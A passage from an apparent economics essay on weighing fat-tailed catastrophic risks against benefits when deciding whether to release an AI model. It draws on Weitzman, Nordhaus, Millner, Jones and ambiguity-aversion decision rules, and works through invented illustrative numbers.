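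Other economists carried out ordinary cost-benefit analyses to try to show that the method survives. Pindyck (2009), in *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy*, fitted a distribution to a mean warming of 3°C, a 5% chance of at least 7°C and a 1% chance of at least 10°C. He found that society would generally give up less than 2% of consumption, now and for ever, to limit the warming. This is useful evidence that taking rare outcomes seriously doesn't automatically justify drastic action, but it can't refute Weitzman, because Pindyck chose a thin-tailed distribution, partly to avoid infinite losses.

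McKitrick, in *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, blames the infinity on Weitzman's use of logarithms, which approximate percentage changes well only when the changes are small. Using exact percentages, he finds that insurance against losses of up to 95% of consumption would cost 13.3% of current consumption. The objection is weak because Weitzman can define his variable as the logarithm of consumption, which involves no approximation. McKitrick's result is finite because he caps losses at 95%, and it is small because discounting over two centuries divides it by about a hundred.

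### When spending only shifts the odds

Horowitz and Lange's equation relies on a transfer that arrives whatever happens. Antony Millner thinks this is unrealistic for climate change, since carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that a catastrophe remains conceivable under a wide range of policies. Cutting emissions makes bad outcomes less likely, but it doesn't provide a guaranteed transfer.

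Millner therefore lets spending change the distribution of future consumption, without guaranteeing any minimum. The benefit of spending a little more is the sum, over all outcomes, of the change in each outcome's probability times its utility. He writes this sum as I(a), where a is again the share of consumption spent. If I(a) is finite at every level of spending, ordinary analysis works. If it is infinite up to some level d and finite above it, the best policy spends more than d, and the analyst can look for it there. If I(a) is infinite at every level, no amount short of everything satisfies the condition for a best policy.

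An analyst could try to avoid this last problem by ignoring outcomes beyond some cutoff, finding the best level of spending, and then moving the cutoff outwards. Millner shows that if the best level converges as the cutoff moves, it converges to spending everything. The spending policy therefore fails Nordhaus's earthquake test.

To see when this could happen, Millner gives the tail a physical form. Suppose that at very high temperatures T, consumption falls in proportion to T^(−γ), so γ measures how steeply damage rises. Suppose also that the probability density of T falls like T^(−g(a)), where more spending can raise g and so thin the tail. The loss of utility at temperature T grows like T^(γ(η−1)). Multiplying by the density gives T^(γ(η−1)−g(a)), and the sum over all high temperatures is finite only if

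g(a) > 1 + γ(η − 1)

Nordhaus's model has γ = 2, and Millner takes g = 2 from a well-known theoretical distribution of how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide. With these values, the condition requires η below 1.5, which many economists would consider low. With Weitzman's steeper damage estimate, γ of about 6.7, it requires η below 1.15. Because g is the exponent of the density, the tail index α is g − 1, and the condition is the same as α > γ(η − 1). At η = 2, the tail index would therefore have to be above γ, which is 2 in Nordhaus's model and about 6.7 with Weitzman's estimate.

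This is a good answer to Nordhaus, who had written that the theorem's analysis no longer applies directly once policies are included, because the analysis does apply after a fairly small change to the model. Millner claims only that nobody can rule out a tail that is fat enough. He also concedes that physics may limit warming by any given date, and he thinks critics of the utility function have a stronger case than critics of the tail.

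The disagreement with Horowitz and Lange is narrower than it looks, because their 2014 article covers investments with uncertain returns. They say the analyst must then consider the joint distribution of returns and the value of future consumption. An investment is worth much less than its average return if it pays nothing in the futures where people are desperate, and much more if it pays mainly in those futures. They accept that some situations remain difficult for cost-benefit analysis.

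### The tail of a release's effect

A developer deciding whether to publish a model controls only the marginal risk, not the world's total risk of catastrophe. So even if the total risk has an infinite expected cost, the cost of the release may be finite. For deaths, the relevant quantity is

added expected deaths per year = ∫ [P₁(x) − P₀(x)] dx

P₁(x) is the yearly chance of an event that kills more than x people if the developer releases the model, and P₀(x) is the same chance if it doesn't. The integral runs over every possible death toll. Subtracting the probabilities before integrating removes any risk that the release doesn't change. An analyst who instead calculates separate totals for release and non-release may get infinity for both, and infinity minus infinity is undefined.

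The first case is a model that could help criminals only with fraud and petty hacking, with losses of at most $1 billion a year. Suppose that the benefits are the same $10 billion as in the illustrative release, and that attackers already have a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster with a tail index of 1, whether or not this model comes out. All these numbers are invented. Expected deaths from the existing danger are infinite, but they are the same with or without the release, so they cancel, and the release leaves society at least $9 billion a year better off. The general danger of engineered pandemics is therefore not a reason to oppose releasing such a model. Weitzman believes that most real cost-benefit analyses concern dangers limited in this way.

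With power utility and no floor under consumption, however, even a small loss can have an infinite expected cost if it also falls on people already close to starvation. This is Weitzman's dismal theorem in reverse, with society losing a sure unit of consumption instead of gaining one. Horowitz and Lange's joint distribution helps here too. Fraud depends on bank accounts and customers, so a ruined society would suffer very little of it, and the losses fall almost entirely on futures where an extra dollar has its ordinary value.

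A cap on harm also settles some cases where the possible harm is much worse than a nuisance. In the illustrative release, if no misuse event could kill more than a million people, the expected harm can't exceed the benefits, whatever the shape of the distribution below that cap.

The answer changes if the release makes uncapped events more frequent. The release then adds 0.1% × (1,000/x)^α to the chance of more than x deaths, and this added risk has the same tail index as the events. At an index of 1 or below, the added expected harm is infinite, whatever the background risk. The table applies Nordhaus's test by raising the cap from 10,000 deaths to roughly the population of the world, ignoring any deaths in an event beyond the cap.

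| Largest death toll allowed | Yearly harm, tail index 2 | Yearly harm, tail index 1 | Yearly harm, tail index 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $19 million | $33 million | $53 million |
| 1 million | $20 million | $79 million | $620 million |
| 100 million | $20 million | $125 million | $6.3 billion |
| 8 billion | $20 million | $169 million | $57 billion |

At an index of 2, the rows after the first make little difference. At an index of 1, the harm never converges, so it formally meets Nordhaus's definition of strong tail dominance. Yet it grows so slowly that even with everyone on Earth at risk, it is less than 2% of the benefits. The decision can therefore be easy even when the expected value is infinite, as long as the analyst accepts a cap of realistic size. At an index of 0.5, the decision depends on the cap, because the harm exceeds the benefits once the calculation allows about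 250 million deaths.

Without a cap, the size of the added risk makes no difference either. If the release added a one-in-a-trillion yearly chance instead of 0.1%, the expected harm at an index of 1 or below would still be infinite. Taken literally, this would forbid publishing a biology textbook, which presumably also raises the chance of an attack by some tiny amount. The critics can fairly treat this as a reductio. With any cap, the expected harm is proportional to the added chance. If the limit is 8 billion deaths and the index is 0.5, reducing the added chance from 0.1% to one in a trillion reduces the yearly harm from $57 billion to $57. But the result then depends heavily on the cap, which the analyst has to defend.

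A release might also leave the number of attacks unchanged but make the worst ones worse, for example by helping a skilled group overcome the obstacle that would have kept its attack small. Suppose that misuse events killing at least 1,000 people already have a 1% yearly chance and a tail index of 2, and that the release lowers the index. These numbers are also invented, and they replace the added 0.1%. If the index falls to 1.5, the release adds 10 expected deaths a year, which cost $100 million. A fall to 1.1 costs $900 million, and a fall to 1.01 costs $9.9 billion, almost equal to the benefits. At 1 or below, the cost is infinite, even if the index was already below 1 before the release, because far enough out the fatter tail outweighs the thinner one by any factor.

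Someone counting incidents would not notice this, because the world would still see about one such event per century. But the chance that it killed more than a million people would be 500 times higher at an index of 1.1 than at 2. Withholding the model acts like spending in Millner's equation, where more spending keeps the tail thinner. If withholding keeps the index above 1 and release would lower it to 1 or below, the uncapped sum favours withholding over any finite benefit of release.

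Pricing every death at $10 million may make these thresholds look easier to meet than they are. If the worst events also impoverish the survivors, Millner's stricter condition applies. Suppose that consumption falls in proportion to the square of the death toll (γ = 2) and that η is also 2. Then the expected cost is finite only if the tail index is above 2, and even the case that looked safest in the table fails that test.

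Horowitz and Lange's argument suits precautions that work whatever happens. Food stores and shelters come fairly close, and a society can choose a sensible finite amount to spend on them even if the first unit is infinitely valuable to it. Withholding a model only changes the odds of harm, so the developer needs to know how release changes the probability of the largest events. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. For releases, the critics' reply succeeds if the added harm has a defensible cap that keeps it below the benefits, or if its tail is thin enough for the expected loss to be finite. It fails if the model makes uncapped disasters with a very fat tail even slightly more likely. In that case, only a limit on the damage, or on how much society minds it, can make the expected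 loss finite.

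## The view that damages are bounded

The world's population limits the damage that misuse can do. No event can kill more than about 8 billion people, so at $10 million per life the largest possible loss is $80,000 trillion, or roughly 800 years of world consumption at $100 trillion a year. Because that loss is finite, the expected loss is finite too, however fat the tail. People also accept small risks of death in return for finite sums, which suggests that they don't regard even their own deaths as infinitely bad. But a finite expected loss isn't necessarily useful for making a decision.

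### What an asteroid is worth

Nordhaus argues for treating the loss from a catastrophe as finite, using the example of an asteroid that has a tiny chance of hitting the Earth and ending all consumption. Under power utility with η above 1, zero consumption is infinitely bad, so if we could deflect the asteroid for $10 trillion, we should pay it however small the chance of impact. Nordhaus tries probabilities as low as 10^(−1,000,000), and the formula still implies that society should spend a large fraction of world income, "short of going extinct to prevent extinction".

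Nordhaus proposes treating near-zero consumption as people treat their own deaths, as extremely but not infinitely undesirable. If the loss from an impact is $80,000 trillion, deflecting the asteroid is worth $10 trillion only if the chance of impact is at least one in 8,000. If the chance is one in 10 billion, deflection is worth $8 million, and if it is 10^(−20), less than a tenth of a cent.

These prices make sense only while they are small compared with income. By the same arithmetic, removing a 50% chance of extinction would be worth 400 years of world consumption, which nobody could pay. An analyst calculating how much to spend to reduce a large risk has to account for each further payment reducing welfare more than the last.

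### Utility with a worst case

Millner shows how to build the limit into the utility function. For η above 1, his alternative to power utility is, up to a constant factor,

U(c) = −(ν + c/η)^(1−η)

If ν is zero, this is ordinary power utility. If ν is positive, utility and marginal utility are both finite even at zero consumption. Relative risk aversion is then c/(ν + c/η), which is close to η at high consumption and falls to zero as consumption does.

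The choice of ν matters a lot. With η = 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth about 2,600 times as much to someone with nothing as to someone with today's consumption if ν is 0.01, 36 times as much if ν is 0.1, and only 2.25 times as much if ν is 1. Millner used the function with a very fat-tailed distribution and an η of 4 to calculate Weitzman's price of a sure unit of future consumption. The price changed by a factor of about 100 million as ν went from 0.001 to 1, but hardly changed above 1. He concludes that a ν above 1 may suit fat-tailed risks, and that Weitzman was wrong to say a bound only replaces infinity with an arbitrarily large number.

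But that stability has an implication that is hard to square with how most people think about starvation. With an η of 4 and a ν of 1, an extra unit of consumption is worth only 2.4 times as much to a person with nothing as to a person with today's consumption. Millner admits that ν needs a justification and that one is hard to find.

He also shows that society's loss can be infinite even if no individual's is. Suppose everyone's consumption falls to c, and each person's utility is −(b + c)^(−φ), where b is a small positive number and φ is higher for more cautious people. At zero consumption this is −b^(−φ), which is finite for everyone. Millner assumes that cautious people get rarer roughly exponentially as φ rises. If b is 0.1, each extra unit of φ makes the loss at zero consumption ten times larger but might make such people only about 2.7 times rarer, so the losses sum to infinity. With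 these invented numbers, the total is already infinite when consumption falls to 27% of today's level.

Millner uses this result against the asteroid argument. Nordhaus infers from low spending on asteroid defence that society would pay little to avoid such catastrophes. Millner replies that those spending decisions are made by small groups that probably don't include the most risk-averse people.

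This is a fair warning against inferring society's values from the behaviour of a few people, but it is a weak reason to expect an infinite loss. Any real population has a most cautious member, so the total loss is finite, although a handful of people may account for nearly all of it. The result also depends on how the analyst adds up utilities. If everyone's worst possible loss counted equally, no group of extremely cautious people could dominate the sum. Millner accepts that a critic could reject either the unlimited range of caution or the rule for adding utilities.

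### Large sums from finite losses

Even if damages are bounded, preventing a catastrophe can justify large spending. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) puts a finite value on every life and still finds a case for spending a large share of national income to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone, through misuse or through the actions of a superintelligent system. Jones takes the development of AI as given, unlike in his 2024 article on how much risk faster growth could justify.

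In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end of that period, extinction either happens or doesn't. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = e × δ × V

Here e is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk that remains, and V is the value of a person's future life, measured in years of present consumption.

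Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk if society spends nothing. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average American consumption. Allowing for the ten years that will have passed and discounting at about 1% a year reduces this to roughly 120 years. The baseline gives no weight to future generations and sets η to 2.

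The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for a decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At that level of spending, e is 0.275. V drops to about 100, because people who have given up so much consumption value what is left more highly. The next table shows how the result changes when Jones varies one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly share of GDP |
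|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The optimal level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero. Spending nothing can be optimal because the first dollar of safety spending has a finite benefit, which may be worth less than a dollar. This would be the case, for example, if the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

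Nobody has spent money on this kind of safety at such a scale, so the inputs for how well the spending works are the least certain, and Jones varies them widely. As a sanity check, he points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion using the US government's standard methods. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They derive a risk of about 1.85% per decade from published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. At that risk, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

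They then consider a package of precautions, such as better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of them, so the package would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Under less cautious assumptions, including a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

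The weak point in the argument is the estimated cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley support the figure of 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package costs more than it is worth if the true figure is below about 0.06 points. Their case for preventing pandemics is stronger because it need not rely on an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another pandemic like it by 0.2 points is worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost.

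### A cap on the illustrative release

Jones considers only one size of disaster, and Shulman and Thornley only a minimum size. A developer deciding on a release faces a whole range. Suppose that deaths follow a power law from the minimum m, here 1,000, up to a cap H, and that larger events are impossible. For any tail index other than 1, the mean severity is

[α/(1 − α)] × m^α × [H^(1−α) − m^(1−α)] / [1 − (m/H)^α]

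At a tail index of 1, the mean damage is m ln(H/m)/(1 − m/H), where m is the minimum damage and H is the cap. At an index of 0.5, it is √(mH). The table gives the results for the illustrative release, which has invented benefits of $10 billion a year and an added 0.1% yearly chance of an event.

| Tail index (α) | Mean severity, cap of 8 billion deaths | Yearly cost, cap of 8 billion | Yearly cost, cap of 10 million |
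|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 1.5 | 3,000 | $30 million | $30 million |
| 1 | 15,900 | $159 million | $92 million |
| 0.5 | 2.83 million | $28 billion | $1 billion |

For the first three indices, the release passes easily and the choice of cap doesn't matter. At 0.5, the result depends on the cap. If an event could kill everyone, the cost is almost three times the benefits, but if no event could kill more than 10 million people, the benefits are ten times the cost. The break-even cap is a billion deaths. With the cap at 8 billion, the release fails whenever the index is below about 0.59. A bound therefore makes the expected cost finite in every case, but the result is insensitive to the choice of bound only if the tail isn't too fat.

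The estimated cost also depends on how the analyst applies the cap. An analyst can rule out events above the cap, or include them but count only the deaths up to the cap, as in the earlier version of Nordhaus's test. The second method doubles the cost at an index of 0.5, to $57 billion with a cap of 8 billion deaths. If two analysts agree on an index of 0.5 and a cap of 500 million deaths, the one who rules out larger events gets a cost of $7 billion and approves the release, while the other gets $14 billion and rejects it.

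### Capping deaths and capping welfare

Weitzman had this kind of sensitivity in mind when he replied to Nordhaus. He again objected that, with any kind of bound, the answer depends on "obscure details" of how the analyst thinned the tail. He also pointed out that Nordhaus uses a power utility function in all his climate modelling. If its extreme results are a reason to distrust the function, Nordhaus's moderate results are suspect too.

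A natural limit seems less arbitrary, and Nordhaus looked for one in 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data. Carbon dioxide warms the planet, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the simple statistical link between the two overstates how much warming carbon dioxide causes and can serve as an upper limit. Nordhaus suggested cutting off the distribution at about 12°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, which he thought would rule out strong tail dominance.

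Weitzman had already argued that a limit on temperature wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't limit the loss of welfare. Millner agrees and notes that the usual damage formulas leave some consumption at any finite temperature, even one at which human blood would boil. If consumption really reaches zero at some lower temperature, a cap on warming may not rule out the worst case.

Deaths are a better thing to cap than degrees of warming, because they are themselves most of the harm and the world's population gives a natural cap of about 8 billion. If the index is 0.5, however, the illustrative release fails with that cap and passes only with one below a billion. Population can't justify the lower cap, which would need evidence about how far a pathogen could spread or how well some countries could isolate themselves. The price put on each death is also less well founded than the cap on deaths,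 because survivors' losses depend on a bound on welfare, which in Weitzman's model means choosing λ.

### Leaving out very small probabilities

Analysts can also limit the sum by ignoring events that are too unlikely. Nordhaus's town planners did this when they began with earthquakes that have at least a 1% yearly chance. In the illustrative release, with an index of 0.5 and a cap of 8 billion, events that kill more than a billion people have a yearly chance of only about one in 1.5 million but account for nearly two-thirds of the expected harm.

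If the analyst ignores any death toll that the release has less than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of exceeding, the cost falls from $28 billion to about $7 billion and the release passes. With a cutoff of one in 10 million, the cost is $22 billion and the release fails. It is hard to justify choosing one cutoff over the other without appealing to the result it gives.

Whether a risk falls below a fixed cutoff also depends on how the analyst divides up decisions. A chance of one in 1.5 million applies to one release in one year, and each developer could ignore it. But if fifty developers each made a similar release and kept it available for twenty years, the combined chance of an event killing more than a billion people would be about one in 1,500, which no government should ignore.

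A more principled cutoff follows from the bound itself. Millner cites a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky about choices under bounded utility. If one option is better than another, changing what happens in events below some small probability can't reverse the ranking. Millner concludes that very unlikely outcomes don't affect the choice of policy.

That is true only of outcomes that are unlikely enough, and how unlikely they must be depends on the decision. For the illustrative release, the benefits are $10 billion and the worst loss is $80,000 trillion, so no event with a yearly chance below one in 8 million can outweigh the benefits by itself. If only American lives count, as in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the threshold is about one in 330,000. The benefits and the worst loss determine these thresholds, so the analyst doesn't have to choose them. Grouping releases together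 doesn't change them either, since fifty similar releases bring fifty times the benefits and fifty times the risk.

Another reason some people give for leaving out the worst cases is that nobody can estimate their probability. Dethier, in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman really disagree about whether this is a good reason. Both accept that nobody knows how unlikely the worst climate outcomes are. Nordhaus, at least in 2007, treated this as a reason to leave them out, and Weitzman as a reason to include them. Dethier concludes that more climate data can't settle the question directly, because the question is which possibilities an economic model should consider, and that properly depends partly on practical and ethical reasons.

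A strong practical reason for including disasters that nobody can estimate in a release decision is that they may contribute most of the expected harm, and a developer who could ignore them would have a motive not to investigate. But an analyst can't include everything conceivable. Dethier gives an alien invasion as an example of a possibility beyond all experience, and few people would want a release decision to depend on that.

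### Whether extinction costs more than 8 billion deaths

All these figures equate human extinction with 8 billion deaths. Many philosophers believe that it would be far worse, because it would also prevent every later life. If they are right, the current population does not set the upper bound on damages. Suppose that a trillion people might live in the future and that each of their lives is also valued at $10 million. The threshold for the illustrative release then falls from one in 8 million a year to about one in a billion. If there is no limit to the number of future people, the possible loss is unbounded again.

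Discounting can restore a limit on damages. At 3% a year, a life saved 500 years from now counts for less than a millionth of a life saved today. Jones avoids the issue by adding only one future generation, whose members count for twice as much as people alive now because they have their whole lives ahead of them. This triples the value at stake but doesn't quite double optimal spending.

Population ethics complicates Weitzman's model as well. Millner observes that the model in effect judges a future by the average welfare of the people alive in it, regardless of how many there are. He prefers a rule that subtracts a "critical level", the utility at which an extra life makes the world neither better nor worse, from average utility and multiplies the result by the number of people. Poverty after a catastrophe then carries less weight, because fewer people are alive to suffer it. If η is 2,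 the expected loss is finite as long as population shrinks more than proportionally with consumption as consumption approaches zero. Millner thinks this is very likely, but says only bounded utility guarantees a finite result for every possible risk.

Shulman and Thornley would not have governments give extinction extra weight for the future generations it would prevent. Many citizens don't think it would be an overwhelming loss if those generations never existed. A government that treated it as one would also have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to fund sealed underground colonies and large salaries for researchers who stay out of dangerous fields. Voters would soon remove such a government. Shulman and Thornley believe that policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk almost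 as much. They would add projects that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges, only when citizens are willing to pay for them.

This is a good argument about what a democracy can sustain, but it doesn't show that extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves. It also applies less well to a private developer, because voters can't remove a company's management, and most of the people a release puts at risk live in countries where the company has never needed anyone's consent.

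## Ambiguity aversion as a decision rule

A bound on damages makes the expected loss finite, but the analyst still needs a probability for every outcome up to the bound, and experts may disagree about those probabilities. Suppose two hypothetical groups of experts assess the illustrative release. The first group thinks the death toll has a tail index of 2, which gives an expected cost of $20 million a year. The second thinks the index is 0.5, with a cap of 8 billion deaths, and the formula for bounded damages then gives an expected cost of $28.3 billion a year. Since the benefits are still $10 billion a year, the release gains $9.98 billion a year under the first group's mild model and loses $18.3 billion a year under the second group's severe model.

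Expected utility theory handles the disagreement by averaging. If the severe model gets a weight of 10%, the average cost is about $2.85 billion, and release comes out ahead until the weight reaches about 35%. But the 10% is a guess about which experts are right, and many decision theorists doubt that it should count the same as a 10% chance in a fair lottery. People who dislike unknown odds more than known ones are ambiguity-averse, and economists have built several decision rules that treat this dislike as reasonable.

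### Ellsberg's urn

The classic evidence for ambiguity aversion comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), which describes an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People first choose between winning $100 if the next ball drawn is red and winning $100 if it is black. Most choose red. They then choose between winning $100 if the ball is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. Most now choose black or yellow.

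No probabilities can justify both choices. Anyone who bets on red over black presumably thinks red is more likely. Adding yellow to both bets raises the chances of winning by the same amount, so that person should also prefer red or yellow to black or yellow. The usual pair of choices violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two options pay the same in some event, that payment shouldn't affect the choice between them.

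Ellsberg put hypothetical questions to colleagues and seminar audiences rather than running a controlled experiment. He gave them time to think and let them change their answers. Some did, but others, including Savage, stuck to their choices even after seeing the conflict. These responses are weak evidence about the general public, but they do count against the idea that only careless people choose this way. A minority preferred the ambiguous bets, and Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable.

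In Ellsberg's explanation, people don't expect the worst but act as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimate. His rule scores each option as

ρ × (value on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (value on the worst plausible probabilities)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the decision-maker's confidence in the best estimate. With a 10% weight on the severe model, the best estimate for the illustrative release is a net gain of $7.15 billion a year, and the worst case is a loss of $18.3 billion. Ellsberg's rule therefore favours release only if ρ is above 72%, which is a lot of confidence to have in a guess.

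### Choosing by the worst model

Gilboa and Schmeidler dropped the best estimate altogether in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The decision-maker has a set C of probability distributions and values an option f at

V(f) = min E_π[u(f)], over every distribution π in C

Here u is utility and E_π is the expected value if π is the true distribution. The rule is to choose the option with the highest V, which maximises the minimum expected utility, hence the name "maxmin". This explains the choices people make in the urn example. In the first choice, red has exactly a one-in-three chance of winning, whereas there may be no black balls. In the second, black or yellow has exactly a two-in-three chance, whereas red or yellow might have only a one-in-three chance. In the illustrative release, the worst expected result is a loss of $18.3 billion from releasing and zero from withholding,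 so the maxmin choice is to withhold.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms. Under the most distinctive one, if two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person may be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, but tossing a coin to pick the colour gives them an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The axiom allows them to prefer the coin toss to either bet.

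*Objective and Subjective Rationality* links maxmin to a less demanding standard, under which an option is objectively rational if it does at least as well as the alternative on every distribution in the set. Neither releasing nor withholding meets this standard in the illustrative release. But if no event could kill more than 10 million people, the cost under the severe model would fall to $1 billion, and releasing would be better under both models. The experts' remaining fifty-fold disagreement about the harm would then not affect the decision.

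When the models support different decisions, maxmin ignores how credible each one is. It requires withholding release whether the severe model has a weight of 10% or one in a million, as long as that model is in the set C. Defenders can reply that C need not contain every proposed model. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set comes from the person's own choices, and a very far-fetched model might not be in it.

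This reply creates another difficulty, because the maxmin set mixes beliefs with attitudes toward ambiguity, in the view of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), who wanted to keep the two apart in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. If a regulator uses a larger set than a developer, the regulator may have different evidence or may be more cautious. An outsider can't tell which, but the difference matters because more research could settle only a disagreement about evidence.

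### Giving the worst model extra weight

The smooth model has two stages. The decision-maker first calculates the expected utility of an option on each model separately. A function φ then transforms each result, and the decision-maker averages the transformed results using μ, the weight on each model:

V(f) = Σ μ(π) × φ(E_π[u(f)])

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If φ is concave (rising less and less steeply), a bad result under one model counts for more than an equally large good result under another. The weights represent what the person believes, and the curvature of φ represents how much they mind not knowing which model is right. Klibanoff and colleagues show that the rule approaches maxmin as the curvature increases without limit.

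The curvature of φ can greatly affect the release decision. Klibanoff and colleagues show that φ(x) = −e^(−θx)/θ represents constant ambiguity aversion, with a higher θ meaning more aversion. The table applies this function to the two models of harm, with x as the net benefit in billions of dollars a year and utility proportional to money. To illustrate each value of θ, the middle column gives the largest loss the decision-maker would accept from a policy that gains $10 billion under one model and loses money under another, with equal weight on each.

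| Ambiguity aversion (θ) | Largest loss accepted against a $10 billion gain | Weight on the severe model that reverses the release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (averaging) | $10 billion | 35% |
| 0.05 | $6.6 billion | 21% |
| 0.1 | $4.9 billion | 11% |
| 0.2 | $3.1 billion | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | $1.4 billion | 0.01% |

With a 10% weight on the severe model, the decision changes at a θ of about 0.105. Someone who would risk losing roughly half of what they might gain is therefore close to indifferent about the release, and anyone noticeably more cautious would withhold. This level of caution is not extreme, but we have no good way of choosing θ for a whole society, and hypothetical $100 bets on coloured balls are a poor guide.

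### Choosing by the largest regret

Savage proposed another rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision (1951)*. The regret of an option on a given model is how much worse it does than the best available option on that model. Minimax regret chooses the option f whose largest regret is smallest:

minimise, over f, the largest value over all π of [max_g E_π[u(g)] − E_π[u(f)]]

where g runs over all the available options.

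| | Mild model is right | Severe model is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | gain of $9.98 billion | loss of $18.3 billion | $18.3 billion |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | $9.98 billion |

Minimax regret therefore also favors withholding, but unlike maxmin, it counts the benefits that withholding gives up. The two rules disagree if the severe model's cost is between $10 billion and about $20 billion a year, which is the case if the cap on deaths is between 1 billion and 4 billion. In that range, maxmin still favors withholding because release might do net harm, while minimax regret favors release because the net benefit that withholding might give up is larger than the net harm that release might do.

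Oddly, adding an option that the developer rejects can change which of the other options minimax regret favours. Suppose the developer could instead release a more powerful model that would gain $20 billion a year if the mild model of harm is right and lose $30 billion if the severe one is. The largest regret from withholding rises to $20 billion, while the largest regret from the original release stays at $18.3 billion. Minimax regret now favours the original release, although nothing about that release has changed. A company could exploit this by listing ambitious plans that it does not intend to carry out.

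### What ambiguity aversion does to climate policy

*Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (Millner, Dietz and Heal, 2010) applies the smooth model to emissions cuts. In theory, greater ambiguity aversion can lead to more or less abatement. In Nordhaus's DICE model, however, it raises the value of cutting emissions, and the increase can be very large in some plausible cases.

The economist Rick van der Ploeg (2017) considered a planner who is unsure whether mainstream climate science or a "denier" model is right. As the probability of the denier model rises, peak warming under the best policy rises from 3.4°C to 7°C. Ambiguity aversion lowers this peak because the denier model predicts higher welfare, so an ambiguity-averse planner acts as if it were less likely than they believe. As the aversion grows without limit, the peak falls to 3.4°C, whatever probability the planner gives the denier model.

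That limit is maxmin again, and it gives the same policy to a planner who is almost sure the deniers are right as to one who is almost sure they are wrong. Van der Ploeg's more useful finding for a government is that the best policy changes little across reasonable levels of scepticism, because a modest chance that the problem is imaginary does little to reduce the value of precautions. The illustrative release is harder, since the experts who fear the worst are in the minority and the decision depends on the size of that minority.

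*Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, by Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, separates the effect of people's attitudes toward model uncertainty from the effect of disagreement between models. They measure how far models disagree about climate catastrophes, using probabilities collected from experts, and feed the result into a climate-economy model. A similar study of AI misuse would have much less data. Righetti's eleven reviewers estimated the yearly chance of one kind of epidemic, but a release decision also requires their views on the tail.

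### Whether averaging already does the job

Weitzman thought that averaging could by itself account for the dislike of unknown odds, since it fattens the tail. Averaging does fatten the tail in the two-model case. On the mild model, an event has a one-in-a-million chance of killing more than a million people. Giving the severe model a 10% weight makes that about 3,000 times more likely. The severe model also accounts for all but $18 million of the $2.85 billion average cost, so the average already depends mostly on the experts who fear the worst.

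Weitzman's argument works for catastrophes but not for Ellsberg's urn, where the bets pay $100 or nothing and so have no fat tail. Someone who averages over the urn's possible contents, with no reason to favour black or yellow, gives black the same one-in-three chance as red. A person who would still pay more to bet on red than on black cares about something that Weitzman's theory leaves out.

Caring about ambiguity may still be a mistake. Ellsberg acknowledged that people who can choose which colour to bet on can let a coin toss decide, which gives them an even chance of winning with the unknown urn. It is then hard to see why they should pay to avoid that urn. A developer cannot hedge this way, because releasing an AI system is always a bet that the mild model of harm is right, and withholding it gains nothing if the severe one is right.

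For a single release, the dispute may not matter much in practice. Someone who withholds out of ambiguity aversion at a weight of 10% makes the same choice as someone who averages with a weight above 35%. The smooth model has the advantage of letting a regulator report the 10% they actually believe and defend the extra caution separately.

### Which models, in what order, and about what

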